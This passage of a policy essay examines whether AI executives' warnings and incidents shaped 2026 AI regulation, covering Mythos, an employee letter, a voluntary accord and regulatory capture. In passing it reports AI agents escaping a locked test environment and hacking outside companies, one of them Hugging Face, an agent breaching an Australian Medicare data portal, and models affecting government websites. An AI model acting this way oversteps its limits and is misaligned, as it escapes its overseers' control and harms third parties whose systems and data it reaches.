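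Mythos also had an effect in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan eventually agreed to a version with federal safety rules. According to LawAI, a legal research group, she wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her. Her explanation isn't conclusive, but it is more direct evidence than timing alone.

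It is hard to say whether Mythos is a case of an event or a speaker influencing policy, because its abilities were real but Anthropic built the model, tested it and decided how to announce it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offers a rough comparison. Kahn reports that it was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave more outside partners access to it, yet the US government scrutinised that expansion less closely. If officials had cared only about what the models could do, they should have treated the two alike. Anthropic's alarming announcement may explain the difference, but Mythos coming first or Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may also explain it.

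Officials responded to a specific danger. Bessent worried about attacks on banks, and the June order dealt with cybersecurity. Eight days after the order, Amodei asked the government to go further and require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The administration has not made those tests compulsory. The June order therefore gives little support to critics who fear that talk of extinction is shaping policy.

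Amodei also asked for the government to have a power, defined by law, to block dangerous models. Two days later, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Officials used export controls rather than the kind of power Amodei had requested. LawAI objects that the authorities they relied on were never designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process. The models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

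A comment published with Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that Washington's real motive was a feud over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The feud may have played a part, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then had to wait for government approval too. Sacks had got a sentence into the order saying that it did not create mandatory licensing, but within a month the government was doing something very similar to licensing.

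### A letter and a phrase

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists this and Mythos among the events that built support for a slowdown. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

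The employees asked the US government to help build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. According to the text Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so society may need "the option to buy time".

In early August, days after the letter, the administration reportedly completed its framework for testing advanced models. The timing probably reflects a deadline in Trump's June order rather than the letter. The order, issued eight weeks before the letter appeared, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to work out how to test models and which ones to cover. The framework was still secret in mid-October, as Conner notes, so outsiders couldn't check whether the letter had influenced its contents.

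The letter had a more visible effect on language. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development", in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, without giving up on government action. Eight days later Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to the employees' website. Hardly any of the 1,200 signatories were famous, but legislators and a chief executive were using their phrase within seven weeks.

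Incidents can influence officials only once officials know about them, and companies often control when they find out. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. By November it was planning tougher AI rules, Information Age reported, and the prime minister had called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government seems to have reacted more to the breach than to any prominent voice, although the breach became known just as company heads were making their loudest warnings.

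Anthropic also chose when to disclose. At the September 29 lunch, Amodei did not tell officials about incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the company told officials on October 8 and the public soon afterwards. Anthropic says it briefed the White House once its reviews were complete, but one official said "they were hiding the ball".

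### What the company heads asked for and what they got

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his September call for a slower pace: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. So even the year's most prominent speaker was responding partly to an event. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction.

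This was a strong test of whether agreement among famous people can change policy by itself. Two days later, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". By the end of the month he had given the company heads something, though much less than Amodei had asked for.

| Amodei's proposal of September 12 | What had happened by September 30 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Companies promised to work with an external auditor |
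| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support | A voluntary accord with no limit on pace |
| Coordination with China and other authoritarian governments | The US and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents |

The first row is the best evidence that Amodei influenced an outcome. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to his own. But NPR points out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also calls for each company to set up strong internal controls and have a board committee review the auditors' reports, but it includes no penalty for failing to do so.

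Amodei's essay probably did not cause the agreement with China, which came during a visit by President Xi, since governments usually prepare such visits for longer than 12 days. Basu (2026) interprets the agreement as Washington's response to a series of safety failures in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

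On November 30 the company heads again called for policy changes. Amodei outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with each laboratory required to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay.

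It is too early to call the warnings a failure, especially in Congress. A Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, and little followed. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Congress rarely regulates technology no matter who asks, its inaction in 2026 is weak evidence about the influence of company heads in particular.

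Prominent voices did get lawmakers to talk about AI, though not always in the way they wanted. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi found that even officials who favour AI wished its leaders would talk less. Some of the lawmakers' interest also had other causes. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in the same week as Amodei's September essay, but it concerned the hacking that OpenAI had disclosed in July.

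### Would the rules favour the people who ask for them?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry, or one company in it, gets the government to make, weaken or enforce rules for its own benefit at the public's expense. A company's support for a rule isn't enough to show capture, because a good rule can also help a business. A critic would have to show that the company influenced the decision, that it gained from the result, and that a realistic alternative would have served the public better.

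Sacks's argument concerns the second of these tests. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers can't. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.04% for one with $50 billion, so a rule that treats both alike does favour the larger one.

The strength of this objection depends on which companies the rules cover. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Start-ups below those thresholds would be exempt. If the November plan keeps the same thresholds, Sacks is wrong about start-ups, but he still has a point about companies just large enough to be covered.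 Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because AI safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

The companies' statements about state laws are better evidence of self-interest. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the plan described how to override state laws in far more detail than how to test models. In the autumn, Anthropic surprised Washington with a draft bill that would also override state laws, a step it had broadly opposed. It later retreated from parts of the bill, and says it accepts overriding state laws only alongside rigorous federal rules.

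One national law would spare both companies from following many different state laws. Whether the public would be worse off depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode them and left the federal tests vague, and records showed that the companies had asked for this, the case for capture would be strong. So far, no such law exists. The year's toughest federal action was also against Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had captured the government through its warnings.

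The opposing account, in which industry lobbying defeats the rules that the warnings call for, fits the events of May better. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both ran companies developing advanced models, spoke privately to the president, and the final order allowed less time for testing. Their lobbying meets the test of influence fairly well, and probably the test of gain. The third test is in dispute, because Sacks believes that slower releases would harm the country. Even so, the May lobbying is a stronger candidate for capture than Amodei's plan, because an actual policy changed afterward.

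Lobbying doesn't fully explain policy either, since it didn't stop the administration from pulling Anthropic's models ten days after the order. The companies also don't divide neatly into two sides. Musk lobbied against voluntary testing in May but supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September.

Companies can also influence policy in subtler ways than either account describes. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk becoming "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose rules that would really hurt them. That reluctance would weaken proposals before any lobbying began. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

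### Do the warnings give executives their power?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial criticized talk of an AI doomsday and argued that it lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) split this claim into three questions: whether executives do dominate, whether talk of existential risk is the reason, and whether their involvement distracts from present harms.

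They accept that executives are prominent, but point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 extinction statement. They think the executives are probably prominent because of their existing power and resources rather than their warnings. They note that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually while playing down risks. They accept that executives who oppose regulation could distract from present harms, but consider this common in profit-making industries.

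Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the conclusion suits his employer. The comparison with tobacco shows that executives can become powerful without warning of catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out that such warnings add to their power.

The events of 2026 allow a slightly better test, because some executives warned more than others. Zuckerberg and Huang were not named among the leaders backing Amodei's September call. Yet both signed the White House accord, Huang sat beside Trump, and Zuckerberg had helped to stop the May order. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, was also at the table, but Basu describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman". This supports Swoboda and colleagues, since executives seem to have got into the White House whether they warned or not.

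The claim that executives use their prominence to push for self-regulation fits Amodei badly. He wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", while Trump preferred self-policing.

Public warnings can also influence policy indirectly, in a way Swoboda and colleagues don't consider. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, a reputation that rests partly on years of public warnings. If those employees helped make Anthropic one of the leading AI companies, the warnings contributed to the power that now gets Amodei invited to the White House.
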